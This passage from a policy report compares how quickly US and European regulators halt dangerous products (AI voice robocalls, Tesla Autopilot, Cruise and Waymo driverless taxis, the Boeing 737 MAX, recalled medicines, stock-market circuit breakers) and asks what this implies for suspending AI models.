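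The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 is the most important statute for AI calls. It generally forbids using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent, and it sets similar but looser limits for home lines.

### The cloned voice in New Hampshire

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's primary election, thousands of the state's voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to skip the primary and save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording, which was made with voice-cloning software.

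| Date in 2024 | Days after the calls | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | 1 | New Hampshire's attorney general announces an investigation |
| 23 January | 2 | Voters go to the polls |
| 26 January | 5 | Bloomberg reports that the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs has suspended the account behind the recording |
| 31 January | 10 | The FCC's chair proposes a ruling on AI voices |
| 6 February | 16 | The FCC sends a cease-and-desist letter to Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put the calls on the network |
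| 8 February | 18 | The FCC publishes its ruling, which takes effect immediately |

Reporters and state officials heard about the calls almost at once, within a day at most. Investigators then had to trace the calls back through several phone companies to Lingo and its customer. The letter came after sixteen days, which is quick for a federal agency but was two weeks after the election. Only the voice-cloning company cut anyone off from the software, by suspending the account.

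On 8 February, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the 1991 Act. It could act this quickly because it was interpreting an existing statute and had asked for public comments on AI calls the previous November. The ruling did not ban voice cloning, and a company can still use a cloned voice to call people who have agreed to it.

The FCC could punish Kramer without the ruling. It fined him $6 million in September 2024, eight months after the calls, for faking the number that appeared on voters' phones. Lingo had agreed to pay $1 million in August.

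A Supreme Court decision has since weakened rulings of this kind. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (20 June 2025), the Court held that federal trial judges need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 Act when they decide lawsuits under it. The FCC can no longer settle for every court in 18 days whether a cloned voice is "artificial", because a defendant can now ask each judge to decide the question independently. Most judges would probably agree with the FCC, since the ordinary meaning of the word seems to cover a synthetic voice.

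### From a letter to a binding order

The letter to Lingo was a warning, not a binding order. Under FCC rules, other phone companies could block all of Lingo's traffic if it did not deal with the illegal calls within 48 hours. The threat is serious because a carrier has no business if nobody will connect to it, but the other companies decide whether to carry it out.

The FCC can also require blocking, which takes longer. It sends the carrier a notice and gives it at least 14 days to investigate and reply. If the reply is inadequate, the agency issues an initial decision and gives the carrier at least 14 more days. After a final decision, the companies that receive calls directly from the carrier have 30 days to start blocking them. These periods add up to 58 days, not counting the time the FCC takes to write its decisions.

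The FCC must hold a hearing before it issues a formal cease-and-desist order, unless the company waives one. Under 47 U.S.C. § 312, the agency must first order the company to explain why it should not be stopped, and must normally give it at least 30 days before it has to appear. The agency can shorten that period where "safety of life or property" is involved, which might cover AI-generated calls that jam emergency lines. It would still have to prove its case at the hearing.

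### Time ranges and the remaining gap

The FTC figures below start from its complaint or announced settlement. The FCC figures start when it learns of the calls, except in the last two rows, where they start from its first formal notice. Neither set includes earlier investigations, which may take years. The longest TRO figure and the upper figures for compulsory blocking and the § 312 order are estimates, because no AI case has tested them.

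| Route | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC: TRO | Same day | About 4 weeks | Fraud cases; an AI provider that contests the request |
| FTC: preliminary injunction | 10 days | 5 months | Fraud cases; the Edwards merger |
| FTC: administrative order | 4 months | 2 years | Everalbum's settlement; Intuit |
| FCC: letter and voluntary blocking | A few days | 3 weeks | The 48-hour deadline; New Hampshire |
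| FCC: compulsory blocking | 2 months | 4 months | Deadlines in the rules |
| FCC: order under § 312 | 5 weeks | More than a year | Notice period and hearing |

Suppose a company trains a hosted model on lawful data, describes its risks honestly, and then learns that the model gives users workable instructions for making a pathogen. The FCC could do nothing, because no phone calls are involved. The FTC could allege an unfair practice and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order under section 13(b). It would have to explain why this case differs from Rytr's and convince the judge that the likely injury outweighs the model's benefits. Neither agency has a general power to suspend an AI model for being dangerous, even for the few days needed to test it.

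## How long do recalls of cars, aircraft and consumer products take?

Unlike the FTC and the FCC, the agencies that regulate cars, aircraft and household goods exist partly to get dangerous products out of use. The US aviation regulator has grounded a fleet within about a day, while the consumer-product regulator once took three and a half years to reach a final order. Usually these agencies issue no order, because the company recalls the product itself.

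### Why most recalls are voluntary

In a recall, a company offers to repair, replace or refund a product it has already sold. Regulators prefer to negotiate recalls because proving a defect can take years. Negotiating also benefits the company, which can influence the wording of the announcement and avoid a formal ruling that customers could use when they sue. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates most household goods in the United States, says in its *Decision and Order Approving Notification and Action Plan* that the terms of a voluntary recall are negotiated, while a mandatory recall has to follow requirements set by law.

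In a voluntary recall, the carmaker itself decides that one of its models has a safety defect. The law then requires it to tell NHTSA, the car-safety regulator, within five working days and to fix the cars free of charge.

A company must report a possible serious hazard in a consumer product within 24 hours of obtaining the relevant information, according to the CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*. A company that is uncertain may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. Under the CPSC's Fast Track programme, if a company stops sales and starts a recall within 20 working days of reporting, CPSC staff do not make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. A company that used all the time allowed would start its recall about six weeks after it first suspected a fault. If a chatbot counted as a consumer product, which lawyers dispute, its provider would have far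 less time to report than the 15 days in Lieu's bill.

### What happens when a company refuses

When a company refuses a recall, the CPSC's quickest response is to warn the public. In April 2021 it told families with small children or pets to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill, which had pulled people and objects underneath it and killed a child. Peloton called the warning misleading but agreed to a recall 18 days after it was issued. Publicity works well on a company that sells to worried parents, but the warning did not legally require Peloton to act.

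Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act lets the commission sue in federal court over an "imminently hazardous" product, one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death or severe injury. The judge can order a recall even if the commission hasn't finished its own proceedings. But the commission has rarely used this power, and preparing a case can take too long for an emergency. In December 1986 it voted to bring such a case over all-terrain vehicles. The Justice Department filed the lawsuit a year later, together with a settlement that the manufacturers had already accepted.

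The ordinary route is a trial within the agency. In July 2021 the CPSC issued a complaint against Amazon over products that it shipped from its warehouses for other companies selling on its website. Consumer Federation of America's *CPSC Issues Decision and Order on Fulfilled by Amazon Products* (2025) reports that the complaint covered more than 400,000 items, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm, children's sleepwear that did not meet flammability standards, and hair dryers without protection against electrocution.

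The case was largely about whether Amazon was legally a "distributor" of the goods, not whether products such as silent carbon monoxide detectors were dangerous. On 29 July 2024 the commissioners decided that Amazon was a distributor, and on 16 January 2025 they issued their final order, which required the company to notify buyers and offer refunds as an incentive to destroy the products. Amazon (2025) sued that March to overturn the order, complaining that the commission had "granted itself summary judgment" instead of writing a general rule for online marketplaces. Buyers had some protection during the case because Amazon had already sent them one round of notices. Still, the dispute over who was responsible delayed a binding order for three and a half years.

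NHTSA faces a similar problem when a carmaker or supplier refuses a recall. The agency has to publish an initial decision and hear the company's arguments before it can issue a final order. The company can contest that order in federal court, where the government must prove the defect again. NHTSA began investigating air-bag inflators made by ARC Automotive in 2015, after one ruptured and injured a driver. It asked for a recall in 2023, and ARC refused. In July 2024, nine years into the investigation, the agency was still issuing initial decisions.

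### Tesla's recall of Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot on 13 August 2021 after Teslas using it had crashed into parked emergency vehicles. Investigators had to determine whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive, which meant separating the system's faults from the drivers'.

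NHTSA examined 956 crashes, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. Of the remaining 467 crashes, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. In the others, the car left the road, 111 times after the driver had inadvertently switched off the steering function and 145 times on a slippery surface. Across the investigation, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

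Officials discussed the findings with Tesla in late 2023, and on 12 December, 851 days after the investigation opened, the company filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars. Tesla disagreed with the agency's conclusions, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). The company changed the warnings and controls but did not halt Autopilot, which drivers could use throughout the investigation and afterwards.

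Tesla sent the changes over the air, so the cars downloaded new software without visiting a workshop. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that the company had updated 1,821,966 cars, or about 90 per cent, by its first quarterly report, which covered the start of 2024. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows 23,728 cars still without the fix two years after the recall.

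Over-the-air repair therefore shortened compliance time, probably by a lot, since owners often ignore letters asking them to book a repair, but it did not shorten decision time. Even if every Tesla had received the update on the day of the recall, drivers would still have waited 28 months for it. Newer investigations are not obviously faster. NHTSA's preliminary evaluation of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system in poor visibility lasted 17 months, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

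The Autopilot update also may not have worked. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update. Owners had to opt in to part of the fix, which drivers could then easily reverse. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the agency tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it could not find a difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

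Nobody knows how many crashes would have happened without the update, so twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that it failed. The camera test is more troubling, but it covers only one condition. NHTSA had reported no conclusion by early December 2026.

### Waymo's fixes came before its recalls

A company that controls its whole fleet can install a fix before it formally decides on a recall. In Waymo's case, Texas officials counted at least 19 occasions on which its driverless taxis illegally passed a stopped school bus. Waymo updated the affected cars by 17 November 2025 but did not file the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, until 10 December.

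The cars continued to pass buses. Axios noted that Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The inquiry is not a finding of fault. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which summarises the agency's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

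Restricting where self-driving cars may drive can be quicker and more dependable than new software. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car slowed down for a flooded stretch of road but kept going. Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles that day by changing their maps and adding weather rules, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). No official had ordered the restriction, and it did not depend on anyone first working out how to make the cars recognise deep water. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, while engineers were still developing the permanent repair.

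### How California suspended Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

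Cruise met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the video it saw at the meeting ended when the taxi first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October.

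Cruise disputed this account at first. A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging, so on either account the regulator left the meeting without knowing about it.

On 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full video, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, including that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV did not have to prove a defect in court or show why the software had moved the car.

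Cruise could demand a hearing within 60 days, but the request would not pause the suspension. Police could impound any car that kept operating under a suspended permit. The suspension of Cruise's driverless cars would last until the company satisfied the department, but it could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

Cruise paused its driverless service in San Francisco, and two days later in the rest of the country, where the California DMV had no authority. It recalled the software in 950 cars on 7 November, two weeks after the suspension. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained either permit.

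This is one of the clearest examples of a government halting a deployed AI system because of physical danger. The decision took eleven days, which is reasonably fast, but the case also shows how much a regulator may depend on the company for information. The DMV knew about the collision within a day but could not judge the taxi's behaviour until it learned that the taxi had moved again.

### The freeway ban on Waymo

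The DMV acted faster against Waymo in November 2026. By the end of June, Waymo had installed the software fix from its earlier recall over freeway construction zones. On 5 November, 129 days later, three Waymo vehicles drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a second incident, a Waymo vehicle tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

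California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November, six days after the Highway 101 incident, in which no one was hurt. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited their repeated entry into construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The taxis could still use ordinary streets, so the department was able to address the problem without closing the service.

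Waymo then paused freeway trips in all its other markets, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 20 November, nine days after the state's restriction took effect, it issued two federal recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for the cars' response to people directing traffic. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

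California also has a quicker measure for emergencies. Under its 2026 rules, police and fire officials can electronically instruct a driverless-car company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the cars must leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The halt is temporary and covers only that area, but officials don't have to investigate a defect first.

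### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed another 157. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in the United States on 13 March, three days after the second crash.

FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) grounded the planes under 49 U.S.C. § 46105(c), which lets the agency's head issue orders that take effect immediately in an air-safety emergency. Planes already in the air could complete their next planned landing but could not take off again. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but the planes stayed on the ground in the meantime.

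The FAA acted without knowing why the planes had crashed, because wreckage from the Ethiopian crash and refined satellite tracking suggested that the two accidents might share a cause. That is a much lower standard of evidence than NHTSA set itself for Autopilot, and it is appropriate for aircraft because a crash can kill everyone on board.

The three-day figure understates the FAA's delay, because the grounding came 135 days after the first crash, that of the Lion Air plane. After that crash, the FAA told airlines to give pilots new instructions but let them keep flying the planes. An internal analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Regulators in dozens of countries, including Canada and the European Union, had already grounded the planes while the FAA was still defending their safety, according to Axios'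 *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

The FAA moved faster after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 on the evening of 5 January 2024. It grounded about 171 similar aircraft the next day, although nobody had died. Inspectors knew where to look because of the panel's location, and the agency could release each plane after an inspection. The 2019 grounding lasted 20 months because Boeing had to redesign flight-control software and pilots needed new training. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) explains that when the agency lifted that order, a separate directive still required changes to each plane before it could fly.

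Airlines can also restore an earlier version of aircraft software. On 28 November 2025, European regulators required urgent repairs to Airbus A320-family jets because intense solar radiation might corrupt flight-control data. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and airlines could fix most of them by reloading older software in a few hours. Three days later, Airbus said fewer than 100 jets still needed repairs. The incident that exposed the fault had occurred on 30 October, so identifying the problem took about ten times as long as repairing most of the fleet.

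### What made the fast cases fast

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX 9 | Panel blows out, 5 January 2024 | Grounding | 1 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Second crash, 10 March 2019 | Grounding | 3 |
| Waymo on California freeways | Highway 101 incident, 5 November 2026 | Permit restriction | 6 |
| Cruise | Crash, 2 October 2023 | Permit suspension | 22 |
| Tesla Autopilot | Investigation opens, 13 August 2021 | Company files recall | 851 |
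| Amazon | CPSC complaint, July 2021 | Final order | About 1,280 |

The biggest difference is that Cruise and Waymo needed the DMV's permission to operate without drivers, while Tesla needed no comparable permit to sell Autopilot. The DMV could withdraw or narrow its permission before proving exactly what was wrong. Tesla's customers could keep using Autopilot while NHTSA assembled its evidence.

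Knowing where the products are mainly speeds up compliance, and is little help until somebody decides to act. The DMV had to contact one company, and the FAA knew which airlines flew the 737 MAX. Amazon's detectors and hair dryers were in other people's homes, where even a perfect order could only encourage owners to throw them away. Tesla could reach nearly all its cars by software, yet its case was one of the slowest.

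The emergency statute let the FAA issue an order without the usual preliminary steps and leave court review for later. NHTSA has no equivalent power to order a defective car off the road at once. But the FAA had the same statute after the Lion Air crash and did not use it to ground the planes. Officials still have to be willing to act on incomplete evidence, and they may be reluctant to condemn a product their own agency approved.

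A hosted AI model already has the equivalent of a known fleet, but in the United States it generally has no operating permit for a regulator to suspend. The Commerce Department worked around this in June 2026 by imposing a licence requirement on two Claude models after their launch, which gave it much the same control over Anthropic as the DMV had over Cruise. However, the DMV was using a power that California had created for driverless cars, with stated grounds for suspension and a right to a hearing.

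## How fast are unsafe medicines withdrawn?

Nobody may sell a new medicine in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so officials can halt sales by suspending that approval. A suspension can take effect on the day an official signs it. But harmful medicines have often stayed on sale for years after the first reports of harm, largely because it is hard to prove that the medicine caused the harm.

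### A request, a hearing or a suspension

The FDA usually begins by informally asking the maker to stop selling the product, because forcing a withdrawal can take months or even years (WBUR, 2025). The company often agrees, as makers of cars and household goods often do.

If the company refuses, the FDA can start the ordinary withdrawal procedure, during which the medicine can stay on sale. Under eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, the agency must notify the company and offer it a hearing. The company has 30 days to ask for one and 60 days to submit its evidence. The FDA's Commissioner can refuse a hearing if no important fact is in dispute, but in *Vanda v. FDA* a federal appeals court overturned such a refusal. Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) suggests that the ruling may limit the Commissioner's ability to refuse hearings.

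The FDA asked Amgen on 16 January 2026 to withdraw Tavneos, its treatment for rare inflammatory diseases of the blood vessels, and Amgen refused 12 days later, according to pharmaphorum's *Amgen baulks at FDA request to withdraw Tavneos*. The agency formally proposed withdrawal in April. FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* alleges that study staff manipulated the results of the main trial, and mentions fatal liver injuries. On 23 July, 188 days after the FDA's first request, Amgen (2026) was still submitting data to support its request for a hearing.

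The quickest way to suspend a drug's approval is under 21 U.S.C. § 355(e). The Secretary of Health and Human Services may suspend approval immediately after finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", and then offer the company an expedited hearing. The statute, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), forbids the Secretary to delegate this decision, so the FDA cannot make it alone.

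### Phenformin and the "imminent hazard" power

Phenformin, a diabetes pill, could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. An FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended removing it from the market in October 1976. On 22 April 1977 a consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, asked the Secretary to use his emergency power, which no Secretary had ever used. He suspended the drug on 25 July, 94 days later, after a public hearing and two reports from the FDA.

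Even then the Secretary gave patients and doctors 90 days to change treatments, and arranged a limited supply for the few patients who still needed phenformin. Doctors and patients sued to keep the drug available. In *Memorandum and Order*, Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension and held that the Secretary could phase it in.

The FDA's estimate of deaths ranged from four to 60 a month, and the agency expected the ordinary procedure to take another six to 12 months. Corcoran found the evidence sufficient despite the wide uncertainty. He rejected the argument that an "imminent hazard" had to be a crisis, and required only a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the time the ordinary procedure would realistically take. On that reading, an emergency suspension is easier to justify when the ordinary procedure is slower.

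Phenformin appears to be the only drug a Secretary has suspended this way. One reason is that a cabinet member must take personal responsibility for the decision. Another is that phenformin's death rate became a benchmark for later cases. When Secretary Margaret Heckler considered the painkiller phenylbutazone in the 1980s, she compared its risk of fatal blood disorders with the rates in the phenformin decision and found no imminent hazard, according to Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*. Companies also tend to give in before a Secretary decides, since few want to defend a product the government has publicly called dangerous.

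### The vaccine that the FDA suspended in a week

Vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products come under a separate regulation, 21 CFR 601.6. To suspend a licence, the FDA needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the product is unsafe, or that another legal ground for revocation exists, and that this endangers health. The Commissioner has delegated the power to suspend to the head of the FDA's biologics centre, so no cabinet member has to sign.

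Vinay Prasad of the FDA suspended the US licence for Ixchiq, a vaccine for the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, in August 2025. On 15 August his staff searched a national database of suspected vaccine side effects and found four new serious reports. On 21 August they asked the manufacturer, Valneva, to stop distribution voluntarily, but Valneva did not indicate that it would. The suspension followed the next day (FDA, 2025).

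In *Suspension of Biologics License under 21 CFR 601.6*, Prasad counted 32 serious cases, including three deaths. Five patients had tested positive for the weakened virus in the vaccine, which he considered nearly certain proof that the vaccine had made them ill. Few medicines leave such clear evidence, but the report that finally persuaded him to suspend the license concerned a 55-year-old man for whom no such test was reported. Government advisers had seen the first serious US cases on 16 April, 128 days before the suspension.

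European regulators temporarily restricted Ixchiq to people under 65 in May, but on 11 July they decided to lift the restriction, six weeks before the FDA's suspension. Prasad relied partly on a calculation that the vaccine would do American travellers more harm than good, even if it worked very well. Regulators can therefore disagree about a halt even when they largely agree about the side effects.

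### Europe's urgent procedure

Under Article 107i of the EU's medicines directive (2001/83/EC), a national regulator or the European Commission can start an urgent safety review of a medicine. If waiting for the review would be too dangerous, a country may suspend the medicine on its own territory at once, but it must tell the Commission, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the other member states by the next working day. The EMA's safety committee then has 60 days to make a recommendation, and a second body normally has another 30 days to respond before any Commission decision. A lasting EU-wide measure is therefore likely to take three to four months, but a national suspension protects patients in that country in the meantime.

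Whether the evaluation comes before or after the halt matters more than how long either step takes. A medicines regulator can stop sales before it completes its evaluation, whereas Article 79 of the AI Act puts the evaluation first.

Even Europe's non-urgent procedure can be faster than a contested American one. The EMA learned of the problems with the Tavneos trial in January 2026, and on 25 June its medicines committee recommended revoking the drug's authorisation (EMA's *Tavneos*, 2026). The Commission made the recommendation binding on 4 August (American Pharmaceutical Review's *EU Finalizes Tavneos Withdrawal as European Commission Confirms Data Integrity Findings*, 2026). The process took about seven months from the first concerns to a decision covering every member state.

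### Vioxx and the cost of an ambiguous trial

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. The first strong warning came in March 2000 from a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis. Patients taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. But no one in the trial took a placebo, so it was unclear whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the explanation that naproxen was protective, and the FDA did not add the findings to the drug's label until April 2002.

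The decisive evidence came from a trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo to see whether it could prevent growths in the bowel. Among roughly 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on the placebo. Merck learned of the result in late September 2004 and announced a worldwide withdrawal about a week later, on 30 September, without an order from any authority.

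Researchers at the University of Bern later pooled the earlier trials and found that the increase in heart attacks was statistically clear by the end of 2000. If they were right, much of the delay came from how people interpreted the data, not from a lack of it. The FDA could have pressed for a placebo trial designed to measure heart risk instead of waiting for one about bowel growths.

A doctor treating one patient could not have known whether Vioxx had caused a heart attack, because older people often have heart attacks without taking any drug. In the placebo trial, about 15 in every 1,000 patients on Vioxx had one of these events each year, compared with about eight on the placebo. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of seven over a year could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each group, the same rates would give about 150 events against 80, a difference that chance would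 very rarely produce.

### Two companies that refused

In 2011, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a medicine based on early evidence if it later confirms that the medicine works. A 2019 study showed that Makena did not work, according to BioPharma Dive. In October 2020, the FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, but its maker, Covis, would not remove it voluntarily.

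The hearing came two years later, and a panel of outside experts voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, Michigan Public reported. The presiding officer, Witten, sent her recommendations to the Commissioner on 19 January 2023 (*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, 2023). Covis by then wanted several months to wind down sales so that women could finish their treatment. The FDA rejected this, Fortune (2023) reported, and withdrew approval on 6 April with immediate effect. Withdrawal took two and a half years from the proposal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*).

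Makena had possible side effects such as blood clots and depression, but the main objection was that it did not work. The FDA would have had difficulty calling ineffectiveness an imminent hazard, so it had little choice but to use the slow withdrawal process.

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys a child's muscles. In June 2025 its maker, Sarepta, stopped supplying it for patients who could no longer walk, after two such boys died of liver failure. On 18 July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments, and Sarepta refused the same day.

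A third death had prompted the request, but that patient had received a different experimental therapy. The FDA pointed out that both products used the same type of virus to carry genes into the body. Sarepta (2025) replied that the other therapy treated a different disease, used a different dose, and was made by a different process. The company also said it had no new safety information about Elevidys patients who could still walk.

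Three days later the company relented and agreed to pause all US shipments from the close of business on 22 July (Sarepta). Shipments therefore stopped four days after the FDA's request, without a formal order. On 28 July the FDA recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk, after concluding that another death, of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil, was unrelated to the treatment. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* noted that the agency did not address the three deaths behind its original request.

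In November the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and added the agency's most prominent safety warning. This made permanent the restriction that Sarepta had adopted in June, while the broader halt lasted less than a week. Because Elevidys is a single infusion that doctors cannot reverse, it was worth delaying treatment for a few days to check whether more children were at risk.

| Product | From a clear warning to the decision to stop | From the decision to the stop |
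|---|---|---|
| Phenformin | 9 months | 90 days |
| Vioxx | 4½ years | Same day |
| Makena | About 4 years | Same day |
| Elevidys, all patients | About a month | 1 day |
| Ixchiq | 128 days | Same day |

The last column measures when sales or shipments had to end. Patients may still have had tablets at home.

### What 462 withdrawals show

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale. They searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, reference books and medical databases for medicines withdrawn between 1950 and 2014 because of side effects, excluding herbal and non-prescription products. For each of the remaining 462, they found the earliest published report of the side effect and the year a country first withdrew the product.

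The median gap between the report of a side effect and the medicine's withdrawal was six years. For medicines launched after 1960, the median was three years, but in a quarter of those cases the gap was eight years or more. Over time, doctors began to report side effects sooner after a medicine's launch (detection), but the gap between report and withdrawal (decision) did not shorten consistently. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that difficulty in proving causation and inconsistent enforcement may explain the delay.

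Medicines were often withdrawn on weak evidence. In 71 per cent of cases, the best evidence available was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients, or a similarly weak type of study. Countries also reached different conclusions. Only 43 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

These figures do not measure how long a regulator needs to act, because they include voluntary withdrawals and start from the first published report, which may have come long after the first injury. A single early report may have been too weak to justify action, so some of the six years may have been unavoidable. The sample excludes dangerous medicines that no country ever withdrew. It also makes withdrawals of recent medicines look faster than they are, because a medicine launched in 2005 could appear only if a country had withdrawn it within about nine years.

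### How far the lesson applies to AI

Investigators can sometimes prove a fault in an AI system much faster than a side effect of a drug. In the earlier blood-thinner example, an investigator could run the versions from before and after the update on the same patient records and compare the doses within hours. Investigators could not check this way whether Vioxx caused a patient's heart attack, because they could not observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A provider that first releases an update to a random share of its users also has something close to a clinical trial, possibly with millions of participants.

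Such a test would prove that the model gives bad advice, but not that the advice injured a particular patient, whose doctor may have ignored it. Causation is harder to prove when the alleged harm is psychological. In a case like *Garcia*, investigators can read every message a boy received before his suicide, but they can't tell from the chat logs what he would have done without the chatbot. Researchers would have to compare large groups of users, as they did with Vioxx, and would need health information that the provider may not hold.

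Unlike most medicines, a hosted AI model may change while a regulator is reviewing it. Phenformin stayed the same chemical throughout the Secretary's 94-day review, but a provider could replace a hosted model several times in that period and argue, much as Sarepta did, that the evidence concerned a different product. A regulator could respond by requiring the provider to keep the old version and show that its replacement passes the test the old one failed. Without this requirement, the provider could delete the version that caused the harm before anyone outside the company had tested it.

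A downloaded copy of an open-weight model does not change, so a test result stays valid for every exact copy. However, the developer usually has no logs of how people used the model.

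## Why can stock trading be halted within seconds?

A stock exchange can halt trading within seconds because it doesn't have to show why a price is falling, whereas a medicines regulator may need years to show that a drug causes heart attacks. The exchange's computers compare the price with a limit set in advance and stop matching buyers with sellers when the price crosses it. Traders call these automatic halts circuit breakers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approves the exchanges' rules and can itself suspend trading in a stock.

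| Layer | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's own controls | An order breaks the broker's preset limits | The order never reaches the market |
| Exchange logic | A price moves too far, too fast | A pause of seconds |
| Limit up-limit down | A stock stays at the edge of its price band for 15 seconds | A 5-minute pause |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 index falls 7 or 13 per cent | A 15-minute halt |
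| Market-wide closure | The index falls 20 per cent | No trading for the rest of the day |
| SEC suspension | The SEC decides that investors need protection | Up to 10 business days without trading |

### From seconds to days

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) runs a market in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. When a price moves too far within a set time, CME's software stops matching orders for a few seconds, according to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The software then works out the price at which trading would resume. If that price is within a wider range, the market reopens, and if not, the pause continues for another interval. In December 2018, CME imposed several ten-second pauses as stock-index futures fell, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even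 harder' falls on equity futures* (2018).

US exchanges share a system called limit up-limit down for individual stocks. Computers average a stock's price over the previous five minutes and block trades too far above or below that average. The margin is usually 5 per cent for large companies and 10 per cent for smaller ones, with wider bands for very low-priced shares. If the average is $25 and the margin is 5 per cent, nobody can trade below $23.75. When the lowest price that sellers will accept drops to that limit, buyers have 15 seconds to accept those offers. If they don't, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.

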